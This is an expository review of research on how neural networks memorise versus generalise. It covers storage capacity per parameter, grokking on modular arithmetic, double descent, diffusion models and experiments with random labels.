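Here hᵢ is the item's position and ĥᵢ is its direction, and an item can be an example or a feature. For T examples in a regular polygon, D is 2/T. As the training set grew, D became small for the examples and large for the five features. The test loss, averaged over four random datasets of each size, had a bump at intermediate sizes. This double descent appeared without noise in the data. The researchers attribute it to the compression, since two numbers can't hold all the information in 10,000.

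Other researchers reproduced the general pattern but not all the numbers. Adam Jermyn, in a comment published with the paper, found that the network began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 for Henighan and colleagues. His test losses in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, also found double descent, using a tenth as many features and several other loss functions.

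The toy network also shows that a network can memorise a repeated example while learning general features. Jermyn trained it on 30,000 examples, with one of them included five times. The network learned four features and represented the repeated example at the fifth corner of the pentagon. This is a small-scale version of what Carlini and colleagues saw with repeated texts, although the toy network does not process language.

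The number of examples the network can memorise in practice depends on the precision of its numbers and on how finely training can adjust them, so its capacity isn't a fixed number of bits per parameter. Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, it could memorise any number of examples by using polygons with more and more corners, provided the examples had no features in common.

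### Other measurements of capacity

Later experiments also show capacity growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at much less than 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. Song and Ye trained small two-layer transformers on pairs of numbers with random labels.

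| Experiment | What the network had to store | Network | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | GPT-style transformers, 16-bit | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | GPT-style transformers, 32-bit | 3.83 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings, very unequally repeated | 12-layer transformers | about 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings, very unequally repeated | One-layer transformers | about 0.5 |
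| Song and Ye | Random labels | Two-layer transformers | 0.785 |

For factual knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, report 2 bits per parameter.

Some of the gap may come from how often the networks saw each string. Nguyen and colleagues made the second most common string half as frequent as the most common one, the third most common one-third as frequent, and so on. A 12-layer run had 200,000 updates of 256 strings each, so the most common string would appear about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. Much of the training was therefore spent on strings that the network had already memorised, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

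The two groups also measure memorisation differently. Morris and colleagues add up the bits saved on every string, including strings the network has only partly stored. Nguyen and colleagues count a string as 100 bits once the network predicts 90% of its digits correctly, and as zero before that. Their estimate therefore leaves out anything the network has stored about strings below the threshold, and counts strings above it in full even when the network still gets some digits wrong.

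Capacity also depends on what the network has learned to do with its parameters. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. Their largest one-layer network could memorise some of the new strings after seeing them once. It had learned a reusable way to memorise, even though the strings had no pattern in common. Part of the network appears to identify the string, while other layers store its digits. The parameters that identify strings are useful for all of them but don't store any string's digits.

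These differences don't change the conclusion about very large training sets. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters could store only half a gigabyte, and its training set would be 14,000 times larger than that. The differences matter more for small tasks, where a network may have room for its data at 3.6 bits per parameter but not at 0.5.

### Choosing the reference model

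The experiments on random strings don't need a trained reference model, but the experiments on text do, and their results depend on the choice of reference model. A model trained on medical records would learn many standard medical phrases. A reference model trained on general web pages would assign those phrases a lower probability, and the difference would count as memorisation. A reference model that had trained on the same text would lead to an underestimate of memorisation, because it could already predict the text.

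*TRAP* (2026) describes one way to avoid both errors, which is to split the data in half and train a model on each half in the same way. The reference model is then trained on the same kind of data, but not on the text being measured. On average, this gives the same answer as Feldman's with-and-without comparison, but the result from a single pair of models is noisy.

The choice of baseline can reverse the order in which a network appears to memorise its examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language with a known grammar and followed three strings that appeared with different frequencies. With a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The order reversed when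 they compared the model with another trained without the string. The frequent strings shared more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model could predict them fairly well without having seen them.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter baseline, the lowest loss that a model reaches on a string without training on it. Even by this measure, the model had often memorised some strings before it reached its best performance on new ones. Memorising and generalising can therefore overlap within a single training run, which is consistent with the results on dataset size.

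### Running out of room and having a reason to generalise

A network that has run out of room for a lookup table can only lower its loss further by finding patterns, but networks with plenty of room also generalise. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had room for far more labels than CIFAR-10 contains, by any of the capacities in the table, but it still generalised from the true labels. Song and Ye found that small transformers with spare capacity can generalise immediately on modular arithmetic. A network therefore doesn't need to fill its capacity to generalise on such tasks.

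Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the role of capacity more directly in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They gave a small transformer a sequence of 100 random items, each with one of two labels, followed by one of the same items without its label. The network could predict the missing label by memorising the label of every item in the dataset, or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. Only copying works for new items. The network memorised when the dataset had far fewer than 10,000 items and learned to copy when it had far more.

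Storing 10,000 binary labels takes 10,000 bits. The part of the network that memorises them has at least 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, so the change happened when the network was storing less than 0.04 bits per weight. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that the relative speed of the two processes caused the change, not a lack of capacity.

Their analysis of a simplified version shows how capacity can still matter. The network learns to copy at a speed proportional to the average probability that its memorising part gives to the wrong label. If that part learns all the labels first, this probability falls almost to zero and the network almost stops learning to copy. If it can't learn them all, some error always remains, and the network eventually learns to copy, however slowly. In this model, limited capacity guarantees that the network will eventually generalise, but slow memorising can make it generalise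 much earlier. Nguyen and Reddy add that the network's design determines whether capacity or memorising speed is the limit that applies.

Jermyn's experiments with the toy network of Henighan and colleagues suggest that the training data, and not only limited capacity, can cause a network to generalise. If the network switched to features because limits on its weights left no room for more examples, stronger weight decay should have made it switch with a smaller training set, but the switch came at the same size. Networks instead learned features once each one had appeared about ten times, even when Jermyn varied how common the features were. A feature has to appear in several combinations before a network can tell it apart from the others. The result was less clear for networks that compressed the list into more than two numbers, so this may not be the full explanation. The theory of competing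 circuits also predicts that the strength of weight decay does not change the critical dataset size.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a task in which speed and capacity each set a separate threshold. Each sequence moves among ten states, and a table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The researchers generated K tables before training and used one for each sequence. A two-layer transformer could memorise the K tables and identify which one a sequence came from, or it could count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Counting also works for tables that weren't used in training.

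When K was below a first threshold, K₁, the network memorised the tables before it learned to count transitions. Between K₁ and a second threshold, K₂, it learned to count first but later switched to memorising. Memorising gives better predictions on the training data, because a network can recognise a familiar table from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate a new one. Generalisation lasted longer as K approached K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)². Above K₂, the network seemed to generalise indefinitely.

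Gibson and colleagues attribute K₁ to a race between the two mechanisms and K₂ to a limit on what the network can represent. K₂ resembles the capacity limit of Morris and colleagues, but their networks still stored as many bits as they could when given too many random strings. Above K₂, the transformer apparently could not reliably store and retrieve any of the tables.

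## The case that the faster process wins

Nguyen and Reddy, and later Gibson and colleagues, found that whether a transformer memorises or generalises can depend on which of the two it learns sooner. Song and Ye apply the same idea to grokking. They timed memorising and generalising in separate experiments and asked whether the two times could predict which networks memorise first.

### Why a rule can be slow to learn

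A rule is often shorter than a lookup table, so it is not obvious why a network should take longer to learn the rule. Varma's team suggested that the reason is that a rule's parts are useless without one another, an idea Varma told Filan came mostly from a blog post by Buck Shlegeris and Adam Jermyn. In the trigonometric rule for clock arithmetic, for example, improving one of the three steps helps little while the weights for the others are still random. A lookup table can grow one entry at a time, because each stored answer lowers the loss by itself.

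In the simplified model that Varma described, memorising depends on one adjustable number, m, while the rule depends on the product of two, u and v. Suppose the right output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Training then changes the numbers at these rates:

rate for m = 1 − m

rate for u = (1 − uv) · v

rate for v = (1 − uv) · u

If all three start at 0.01, m grows at a rate of 0.99 at first, but u and v grow at only 0.01, because the rate for each is multiplied by the other. It takes m 0.7 units of time to reach 0.5, and it takes uv 4.6 units. Halfway through that time, uv is still only about 0.01, so the rule seems to appear suddenly even though u and v have been growing all along. A rule with three such factors would take about 99 units.

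As in Nguyen and Reddy's analysis, a fast table can also slow the learning of a rule. If the network's output is m + uv, where m is the table's contribution and uv is the rule's, the rate for u becomes (1 − m − uv) · v, which falls almost to zero once m is close to 1. The rule then needs something else, such as weight decay, to keep growing.

If u and v both started at exactly zero, they would never grow. Varma considers it an open question why real networks have any initial push towards a rule. The most plausible explanation he had heard was that random starting weights already contain very weak versions of the circuits the network will need.

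### Timing the two processes

Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division, which can be pictured as division on a clock with a prime number of hours. On such a clock, a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For example, on a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They used the ten primes from 97 to 139, trained on half of the possible pairs, and ran each combination of prime and network size with ten random seeds. All the networks had two layers, and Song and Ye varied the number of parameters by changing the width of the layers.

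They measured both times as the number of epochs needed to reach 99% accuracy. They used networks of the same sizes for both, and random labels with the same number of bits as the real training set. For a clock with 113 hours, the training set has 6,328 pairs. The networks choose among 115 symbols (the 113 hours, a division sign and an equals sign), so each random label takes 6.85 bits and the whole set takes about 43,300 bits.

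Memorisation time depended mainly on the capacity fraction, f, which is the number of bits in the dataset divided by the network's capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. The results for all ten primes fell roughly on a single curve:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.11 f) epochs

A network with 200,000 parameters has a capacity of 157,000 bits. For the 113-hour clock, f is 0.276 and memorisation takes about 259 epochs. With 500,000 parameters, f is 0.110 and memorisation takes about 41 epochs. The larger network has 2.5 times as many parameters but memorises the same amount of data more than six times as fast.

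Memorising therefore slows down long before a network is full. The formula probably understates this, because it leaves out the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that hadn't reached 99% by epoch 5,000. At f = 0.486 it gives about 2,700 epochs, but two networks trained for longer took 10,416 and 11,724. At f = 0.559, two more networks hadn't reached 99% after 30,000 epochs.

Song and Ye suggest that the slowdown occurs because stored examples interfere with one another. An update that helps with one example may spoil the answers to others, so only part of it is useful. Suppose a network has P parameters and each of n stored examples blocks c randomly chosen directions in which the weights could move. The average share of an update's squared length that survives is then

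(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If c is 114, the number of wrong answers for each example, about 2.7% survives in the network with 200,000 parameters and 24% in the one with 500,000. The smaller network should then take about nine times as long, which is fairly close to the ratio of six from the fitted curve. But the researchers compared this model with the data only after finding the curve, and nobody has measured c in a real network. The model also doesn't explain why f mattered much less when they used the whole training set for every update instead of small batches.

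### The network size at which grokking begins

Generalisation time also fell as networks grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. For a clock with p hours, the fitted formula is

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11) epochs

For the 113-hour clock, this gives about 125 epochs for a network with 200,000 parameters to find the rule. Memorisation took 259 epochs, so this network should generalise without delay. With 500,000 parameters, finding the rule should take about 45 epochs and memorisation took 41, so the network should memorise slightly sooner and then grok. Song and Ye predict that grokking begins at the network size where the two times are equal.

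Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means exactly the same order. The two sets of sizes are not fully independent, because the generalisation time and the grokking delay come from the same test-accuracy curves.

Some networks with more than enough capacity for the table, which takes about 55,000 parameters for the 113-hour clock, still generalised without delay, so having room for the table is not enough for grokking to begin. The crossing point and the capacity estimate together fit the observed sizes at which grokking began much better than the capacity estimate alone. Adding the prime to the crossing point made no detectable difference to the fit, although ten primes are too few to rule out a small one.

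The predicted sizes were consistently too large. Networks typically began to grok with 32% fewer parameters than at the crossing point. To find the crossings, the researchers fitted a steeper memorisation formula, 2.94 · e^(15.5 f). For the 113-hour clock, this formula puts the crossing at about 240,000 parameters, but all ten networks with 138,000 parameters already showed a delay. The gap also changed with the task and settings, and was about 60% for modular addition and for division with weaker weight decay. The method therefore must be recalibrated for each new setting before it can predict a particular size.

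Random labels may be an imperfect substitute for the real task. A network learning division might use a half-formed rule to fit some of its training pairs, and so finish sooner than with random labels. The researchers also measured training accuracy with dropout on, which makes the network perform worse, but measured accuracy on unseen pairs with it off. When they measured memorisation after each epoch with dropout off, it took between a half and a fourteenth of the time, which would move the crossing towards smaller networks.

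The delays were also short. Song and Ye count any delay as grokking if all ten seeds show it, and the shortest delay at 138,000 parameters was two epochs. In one larger network, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy at epoch 95, a far shorter delay than in Power and colleagues' best-known example. The wave patterns that this larger network's finished rule relied on already stood out by epoch 40. At least in this run, the rule was therefore forming while the network was still memorising.

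### Clocks with more hours

The fitted formulas imply that grokking should disappear on large enough clocks. The number of bits to store grows slightly faster than p², so memorising slows down, while generalising takes slightly fewer epochs. A larger network can keep memorising ahead only up to a point, because memorisation time in the formula never falls below a few epochs, while generalisation time keeps falling. Memorising is therefore faster only within a limited range of network sizes. This range shrinks as p grows and vanishes at about p = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

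Song and Ye tested the prediction on primes up to 199. Consistent grokking became rarer, as predicted, but 168 was not a sharp limit. It still occurred at three network sizes for p = 173 and at one size each for 181 and 191. For 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried had a delay with every seed, though one size at 197 had a delay of one or two epochs with eight of the ten seeds. When they measured the two times directly for primes between 173 and 197, the curves still crossed, which the formulas had ruled out.

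They also reduced the share of pairs used for training at p = 197. A smaller training set contains fewer bits to memorise, so memorising should become the faster process again. Grokking did return, at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%. Power and colleagues also found that grokking mostly occurs when the training set is only just large enough.

### Diffusion models that generalise first

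Some networks instead memorise long after they generalise. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns by predicting the noise added to its training pictures. A model that minimised its training loss exactly would only reproduce those pictures, yet diffusion models trained on large datasets mostly produce new ones.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, investigated whether the length of training explains the lack of memorisation. They trained models with 1 million to 16 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and compared their overall statistics with those of real photographs. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less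 than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

In models with 4 million parameters, picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 updates, whatever the number of training photographs, n. Memorised faces appeared only after about 300n updates, or 307,000 for 1,024 photographs. At 190,000 updates, a model trained on 1,024 photographs produced no memorised faces, but by 1.62 million, 47.2% of its faces were memorised. By the same formula, memorising would begin after nearly 10 million updates with 32,768 photographs, and before quality levelled off with fewer than about 330.

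Repetition could explain much of this. Each update used up to 512 photographs, so a photograph from a larger set came up less often. For any set of at least 512 photographs, the model has trained on each one about 150,000 times after 300n updates. If time were measured in epochs, as it was in the experiments on modular division, the memorisation time would not grow with n.

Bonnaire and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using every photograph in every update. Memorisation time still grew in proportion to n, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. But this check covered at most 512 faces and 4,096 examples of artificial data. Results also differ between tasks. Attri and Guth found that image classifiers fit random labels in fewer epochs as the training set grew.

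Bonnaire and colleagues propose that networks learn smooth functions first. The function that reproduces the training photographs changes abruptly between one photograph and the next, while the function that suits faces in general is much smoother. They worked this out mathematically for a simplified network in which only the output layer learns. Its error splits into independent parts, each shrinking in proportion to e^(−kλt), where t is training time, k is a constant and λ differs between parts. The parts that describe the data in general have a large λ that doesn't depend on n, so the network learns them early. The parts that depend on the particular training examples have a small λ, and when the network is much larger than the training set, the time needed to learn them grows in proportion to n.

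Doubling the width of the face models roughly halved both times, so the number of photographs at which the two were equal hardly changed. In modular division, by contrast, a larger network speeds up memorising more than generalising over much of the range tested. The face experiments also used plain gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models are trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The researchers saw the same order with Adam on artificial data but didn't test Adam on faces. They also expect that, with enough photographs, a model would lack the capacity to memorise them however long it trained.

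A diffusion model trained on faces can generalise first and then memorise if training continues for long enough. This order differs from grokking partly because the smooth solution for faces still leaves some training loss that memorising can remove, whereas a network that has learned the rule for clock arithmetic gains almost nothing by also storing the answers.

### Where speed and weight size predict different outcomes

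In ordinary grokking, the two accounts complement each other. Speed explains why the table comes first, and weight size explains why the rule later replaces it. They conflict only if one is supposed to explain the final outcome alone.

Ungrokking is evidence against speed as a complete explanation. The relative speed of the two processes doesn't explain why a network that has already learned the rule would lose it when its training set shrinks. But comparing weight sizes doesn't explain why small networks generalise immediately while larger ones, trained on the same pairs, memorise first.

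The effect of weight decay suggests that both matter. In Song and Ye's experiments on the 113-hour clock, making weight decay ten times stronger reduced generalisation time to about a third. If generalising took exactly as long as weight decay needs to shrink the stored answers, the time would have fallen to about a tenth. They also found consistent delays at two primes without any weight decay.

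These experiments can't show which solution lasts, because the main runs ended as soon as training and test accuracy both reached 99%. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need a task in which the network learns the rule faster but the table needs smaller weights. They could use a training set below the critical dataset size, train with weight decay, and continue long after the network generalised. Test accuracy should stay high if speed decides the outcome, but fall if weight size does, because the network would go back to memorising.

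Networks learn rules very slowly from small training sets. Researchers could speed this up by placing the numbers on a circle before training, as Pearce and colleagues did. But that might also let the rule work with smaller weights, so they would have to measure the critical dataset size again with this arrangement. Repeating the runs without weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would then show whether it caused any loss of the rule.

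## Are random labels as hard to memorise as true ones?

Much of the evidence about memorising comes from networks trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues used them to show that networks can memorise arbitrary labels, Song and Ye to measure how long memorising takes, and Varma and colleagues to measure the weight size of a memorising circuit. The last two uses assume that a network stores random labels in much the same way as true ones, with similar training time and weight size. This assumption holds exactly for a lookup table but is less certain for real networks, which also learn from their inputs and may not need to store every true label.

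### The same number of bits for any list of answers

Suppose a table has to hold one of K possible answers for each of n inputs. There are Kⁿ ways to fill it in. A store of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so it can hold any of these lists only if 2ᵇ is at least Kⁿ, which means that

b ≥ n · log₂ K

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. The entry "ship" takes up as much space next to a photograph of a dog as next to a photograph of a ship. The table also needs a way to identify its inputs, but the inputs are the same in both cases. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, the formula gives about 166,000 bits whether the labels are true or random.

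CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common. When some classes are more common than others, a table can save space by using shorter codes for the common labels. If 90% of a set of medical images were labelled "healthy" and 10% "ill", the table would need an average of 0.47 bits per label instead of 1. Random labels then take the same space as true ones only if they keep the same proportions, as they do when researchers shuffle the true labels.

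True labels can take less space to store if the learner also looks at the inputs. If its rule gives a label the probability q, recording that label takes −log₂ q bits. Zhang and colleagues' smaller Inception network classified 85.75% of new pictures correctly. Suppose a rule gives its preferred class a probability of 0.8575 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Each label it predicts correctly takes 0.22 bits. Each exception takes 5.98 bits, more than a plain table entry, because the record also has to mark where the rule fails. The average is 1.04 bits, or about 52,000 bits for the whole training set. The rule also has to be stored, but only once, so it saves space overall if it takes less than 114,000 bits. With random labels, no rule chosen in advance can be expected to do better than guessing, so the labels still take 166,000 bits.

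The network has to be able to find the structure, though. Labels generated by a cipher with a short secret key would have a short description, but a network that couldn't work out the key would have to store them like random ones.

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) shows how large the difference can be in practice. The researchers started with a network's random initial weights and let them move only along d randomly chosen directions, so training adjusted d numbers instead of one for every weight. They then found the smallest d at which the network reached 90% of its full performance. A plain network with five hidden layers and about 960,000 weights needed 750 directions for MNIST's true labels and about 190,000 for shuffled ones. The 750 directions were enough for a good rule but not for a complete fit, so the comparison is better evidence about the rule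 than about any exceptions the network might store.

For shuffled labels, the number of directions rose more slowly than the number of examples. The number of bits to store must rise at least as fast as the number of examples, so each direction must have held more information when the training set was larger. The paper suggests that the network may reuse some of its machinery for memorising, but says the best interpretation isn't clear.

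### What a network learns from randomly labelled pictures

A network can learn about its inputs even when the labels carry no information about them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a large convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. They then scaled each layer back to its original norm, because training on random labels tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself change the speed of later training. Finally, they gave the network a new output layer and trained it on 25,000 other pictures.

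In one set of runs, with five random classes, the first round of training made the network learn the new pictures faster, whether their labels were real or random, but in another set, with 50 random classes, it made the network learn more slowly. In both sets, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch. The two sets also differed in the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training, so the number of classes may not be the only cause of the difference in speed.

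Maennel and colleagues trace the faster learning to the early layers. The first layer of a convolutional network takes in small patches of the image, such as 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. These numbers vary together; for example, neighbouring pixels tend to get brighter or darker at the same time. The principal components of the patches are the independent directions of this variation, ordered by how much the patches vary along each. Training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal components as the patches.

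The researchers use symmetry to prove this for inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Reversing the sign of every input along one principal component leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. It also leaves the random labels unchanged, since they don't depend on the inputs, and the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The distribution of trained weights must therefore stay the same. But the reversal would change the sign of any correlation between the weights along this component and the weights along another, so that correlation must be zero. The principal components of the inputs are therefore also principal components of the weights.

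True labels could break this symmetry because they depend on the inputs. But Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in networks trained on true labels, probably because a patch of nine pixels contains very little information about what a photograph shows.

To check that the alignment caused the faster learning, they took a small network trained on random labels and replaced its first-layer weights with random ones that kept only the variances and correlations of the originals. This reproduced nearly all of the gain. They also built useful layers without training on any labels, by calculating the principal components of each layer's inputs. The table shows the results for a small network learning CIFAR-10's real labels.

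| Layers built from the inputs | Test accuracy after 100 updates | Test accuracy after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| First three | 40% | 56% |

Three layers built this way did as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels. The copied layers had therefore passed on general information about pictures rather than stored answers.

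The harm comes from the later layers. In the runs with 50 random classes, many units became specialised and then stopped responding to almost all pictures soon after the switch to the new task. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no updates, so the network loses part of its capacity. Widening the network reduced the problem.

Across more than 3,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the first round of training often sped up the second and rarely slowed it down. The evidence is weaker for ImageNet. In one of the two sets of ImageNet runs, only ResNet18 benefited, and it was also the only design whose weights the researchers had not scaled back.

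In *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019) conclude that networks interpolate between their training examples whether the labels are real or random. They trained small plain networks on 1,000 pictures from MNIST or CIFAR-10, then moved in a straight line from one training picture to another with the same label and recorded how far the network's answer stayed the same. The answer usually held all the way along the line, and the results were nearly identical for real and random labels. But along lines through the middle of a triangle of three pictures with the same label, the answer changed much sooner with random labels. With only 1,000 pictures in hundreds of dimensions, few other examples lie near any of these lines, so the result may not carry over to larger training sets.

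### How the arrangement of the inputs matters

The number of weights a network needs to fit its examples depends on where they lie as well as on how many there are. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) describes a method for building a network that fits a given two-class dataset. The first layer cuts the input space with randomly placed flat boundaries. The method then picks a training example from one class and measures how far other points are from it by counting the cuts between them, in one direction only. It adds a unit that responds to every input closer to the chosen example, by this measure, than the nearest example of the other class. One such unit usually covers a roughly ball-shaped region containing many examples. The method repeats this step with an example that no unit covers yet, until it has covered the whole class.

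The number of units needed is at most proportional to

M⁻ + (R/δ) · log(2M⁻M⁺) + Rω

Here M⁻ and M⁺ are the numbers of balls needed to cover each class without coming too close to the other, R is the radius of the dataset, and δ is the smallest distance between the centres of balls in different classes. The last term, ω, grows with the size of the balls' contents relative to their distance from the other class. The number of examples isn't in the formula, so the network doesn't have to grow if new examples fall within the existing balls.

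Random labels remove this advantage. If 1,000 points lie along a line in two well-separated clumps of 500, and each clump has its own label, one ball per class is enough. If a coin toss decides each label instead, the line breaks up into about 500 runs of equal labels, about 250 per class, and each class needs at least that many balls. Doubling the number of points doubles this figure. Neighbouring points now often belong to different classes, so the distance δ also shrinks, and a smaller δ makes the first layer larger. The network comes to resemble a lookup table, with its number of units growing in proportion to the number of points.

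Dirksen and colleagues found only partial support for a fixed network size on real data. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-circles, the network stopped growing at around 800,000 examples. On MNIST, the second layer levelled off for telling 1s from 9s, but grew almost in proportion to the number of examples for 1s and 8s. It did not fully level off for most other pairs of digits either. They suggest that MNIST may have too few examples, or that noise makes the classes overlap. Balls may also be a poor way to describe groups of similar images. The formula gives a size that is sufficient, but ordinary training may find a smaller network. The formula therefore explains why true labels can need a smaller network than random ones, but can't be used to measure the difference for an image classifier.

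A good arrangement of the inputs can reduce the number of weights without reducing the number of bits. Dirksen and colleagues cite a proof that a ReLU network can store any labels for N separated points using a number of weights that grows only as √N, ignoring input size and logarithmic factors. For a million binary labels, this means roughly 1,000 weights. But the labels still contain a million bits, so each weight would have to hold about 1,000 bits on average, far more than the few bits per weight that language models store in practice.

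Distances between inputs also support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that networks fit noise images sooner than randomly labelled photographs because noise images differ more from one another. The distance between two images of independent Gaussian noise with 2,352 values each typically varies by only 1.5%, and even the closest pair among 50,000 such images should be only about 9% closer than average. Photographs include many similar pairs and some near-duplicates. With ten classes, random labelling gives two similar photographs different labels nine times out of ten, and the network then has to turn a small difference in the input into a large difference in the logits.

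The labels take 166,000 bits in both cases, so noise images make memorising faster without reducing the amount to be memorised. Dirksen and colleagues' theorem is about the size of a network, not the time needed to train it, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

### Random labels as a substitute for stored true labels

Researchers who use a random-label network to represent the memorising part of an ordinary network assume that the random-label network only stores answers, and that the ordinary network would store true answers in the same way. The results on pictures contradict the first assumption, because the random-label network also learns some of the structure of its inputs. This matters less for clock arithmetic, where the inputs are bare symbols.

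The second assumption can fail even there. The pairs 50 + 80 and 80 + 50 have the same answer, so a network could store one answer for both. If half of the 113-hour grid is in the training set, the 6,384 training pairs contain only about 4,800 different pairs if order is ignored. Storing those answers takes about 33,000 bits instead of 43,500. Random labels normally give the two orders different answers, so a network trained on them can't save space this way. Researchers could detect this shortcut, because a network that used it would get about half of the pairs left out of training right.

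Rohin Shah, one of Varma's co-authors, has expressed a similar doubt about their own measurements. Discussing the failed power law between logits and parameter norm, he pointed out that the logits came from networks trained on random labels, not from the memorising circuit of a network that was about to grok. He said the two might differ in a relevant way, but did not say how.

If random labels make memorising seem to need larger weights than it does, the true memorising circuit is more efficient than Varma and colleagues' measurements suggest, and the critical dataset size is larger. Their predictions about the direction of the effects could still hold, since any circuit that has to store more answers should need larger weights. Song and Ye's comparison of training times is more sensitive to this error, because it depends on the exact point where two curves cross.

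### Adding random labels to ordinary training

Becker and colleagues avoided replacing the true labels by adding their extra output layer, which predicts random labels, to a network that is learning the true ones. Across networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, the extra layer's accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the accuracy of the same networks under the older method, which trains them entirely on random labels.

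The two methods therefore agree about which networks can memorise more, but they don't show which true labels a network has stored. For individual pictures, the correlation between the extra layer's accuracy and Feldman's score was only 0.08. Noise in the new measure didn't cause this, since repeated estimates for the same pictures correlated at about 0.9.

Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score actually measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the network could have worked out the label from the other examples. Two near-identical pictures that resemble nothing else in the dataset would both have low scores, even if the network had stored both, because it could still learn the label from one if the other were removed. This criticism is fair, but the new measure is also limited, because only the extra layer stores the random labels. For ImageNet, the researchers used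 100,000 different random labels, so the labels for all 1,281,167 pictures contain about 21 million bits. The extra layer has 768 weights for each label, or about 77 million in total, which is ample room to store them. Its accuracy therefore shows how easily a simple layer can tell the pictures apart, not how many answers the main network has stored.

The main network still learns to tell pictures apart, since an extra layer added to an untrained network could not fit the random labels. An extra layer attached after the first block of the trained network also had near-zero accuracy, although little information about the picture should have been lost by then.

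The result also depends on the size of the extra layer. With 1,024 random labels, the extra layer could fit small subsets of CIFAR-100 but not the full training set, while a larger layer reached 100% on the same data. With ten random labels, adding a large enough hidden layer greatly increased its accuracy. The extra layer's accuracy of about 70% on ImageNet therefore doesn't measure the share of the training set that the network has memorised. The measure is more useful for comparing networks or stages of training using the same extra layer.

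Another approach is to give a small share of the training pictures wrong labels and count how many of these labels the network fits. Becker and colleagues did this with 10% of ImageNet's labels. Weight decay, dropout and their own penalty all reduced both accuracy on the wrong labels and the accuracy of the extra layer, which supports using the extra layer as a relative measure. In this test, the main network stores the random labels while also learning a rule. But a wrong label conflicts with the rule, so the network has to overcome the rule's logits to produce it. It doesn't have to do this for a true label that the rule already predicts, so we can't tell from the number of wrong labels it fits how many true ones it has stored.

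### Measuring how much of a fit is storage

Researchers could test the substitution directly on clock arithmetic. They would compare the parameter norms of networks that have fitted the true answers but still fail on new pairs with those of random-label networks that have the same number of training examples and the same logit size. Similar norms would support the use of random labels. Researchers should compare the networks as early in training as possible, because the weights of a partly learned rule would add to the norm before the rule visibly affected test accuracy.

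Even a valid substitute would measure only how hard it is to store a given number of answers, not how many an ordinary network has stored. The Inception network trained on CIFAR-10's true labels fitted all 50,000 training labels and got 14.25% of new pictures wrong. By Feldman's measure, it got the equivalent of about 7,100 training labels right only because they were in the training set. The network may have stored only that many, or as many as all 50,000, including those its rule could have supplied.

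Researchers could narrow this range by disabling the rule in a trained network and seeing which answers remain. If the network had stored every label, its training accuracy should stay close to 100%. If it had stored only the 7,100, training accuracy should fall to about 23%, including lucky guesses. Accuracy on new pictures would fall to 10% in both cases. Researchers can attempt this for clock arithmetic because Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that make up the rule. For photographs, they would first have to find the rule, and the result would be hard to interpret if the rule and the stored answers used the same weights.

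## How the two costs change as the training set grows

A lookup table grows with the training set, while a rule that covers every example need not. The difference is clearest in stored bits. Varma and colleagues also found it in the parameter norm, a measure of weight size, which rose with the size of the training set in their memorising networks and stayed level in their generalising ones. The number of parameters and the training time also rise as a network memorises more examples, at rates that depend on the precision of the weights and the training settings. The comparison is harder to make for photographs and text, which may have no single rule for a network to find.

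### Sending the labels one at a time

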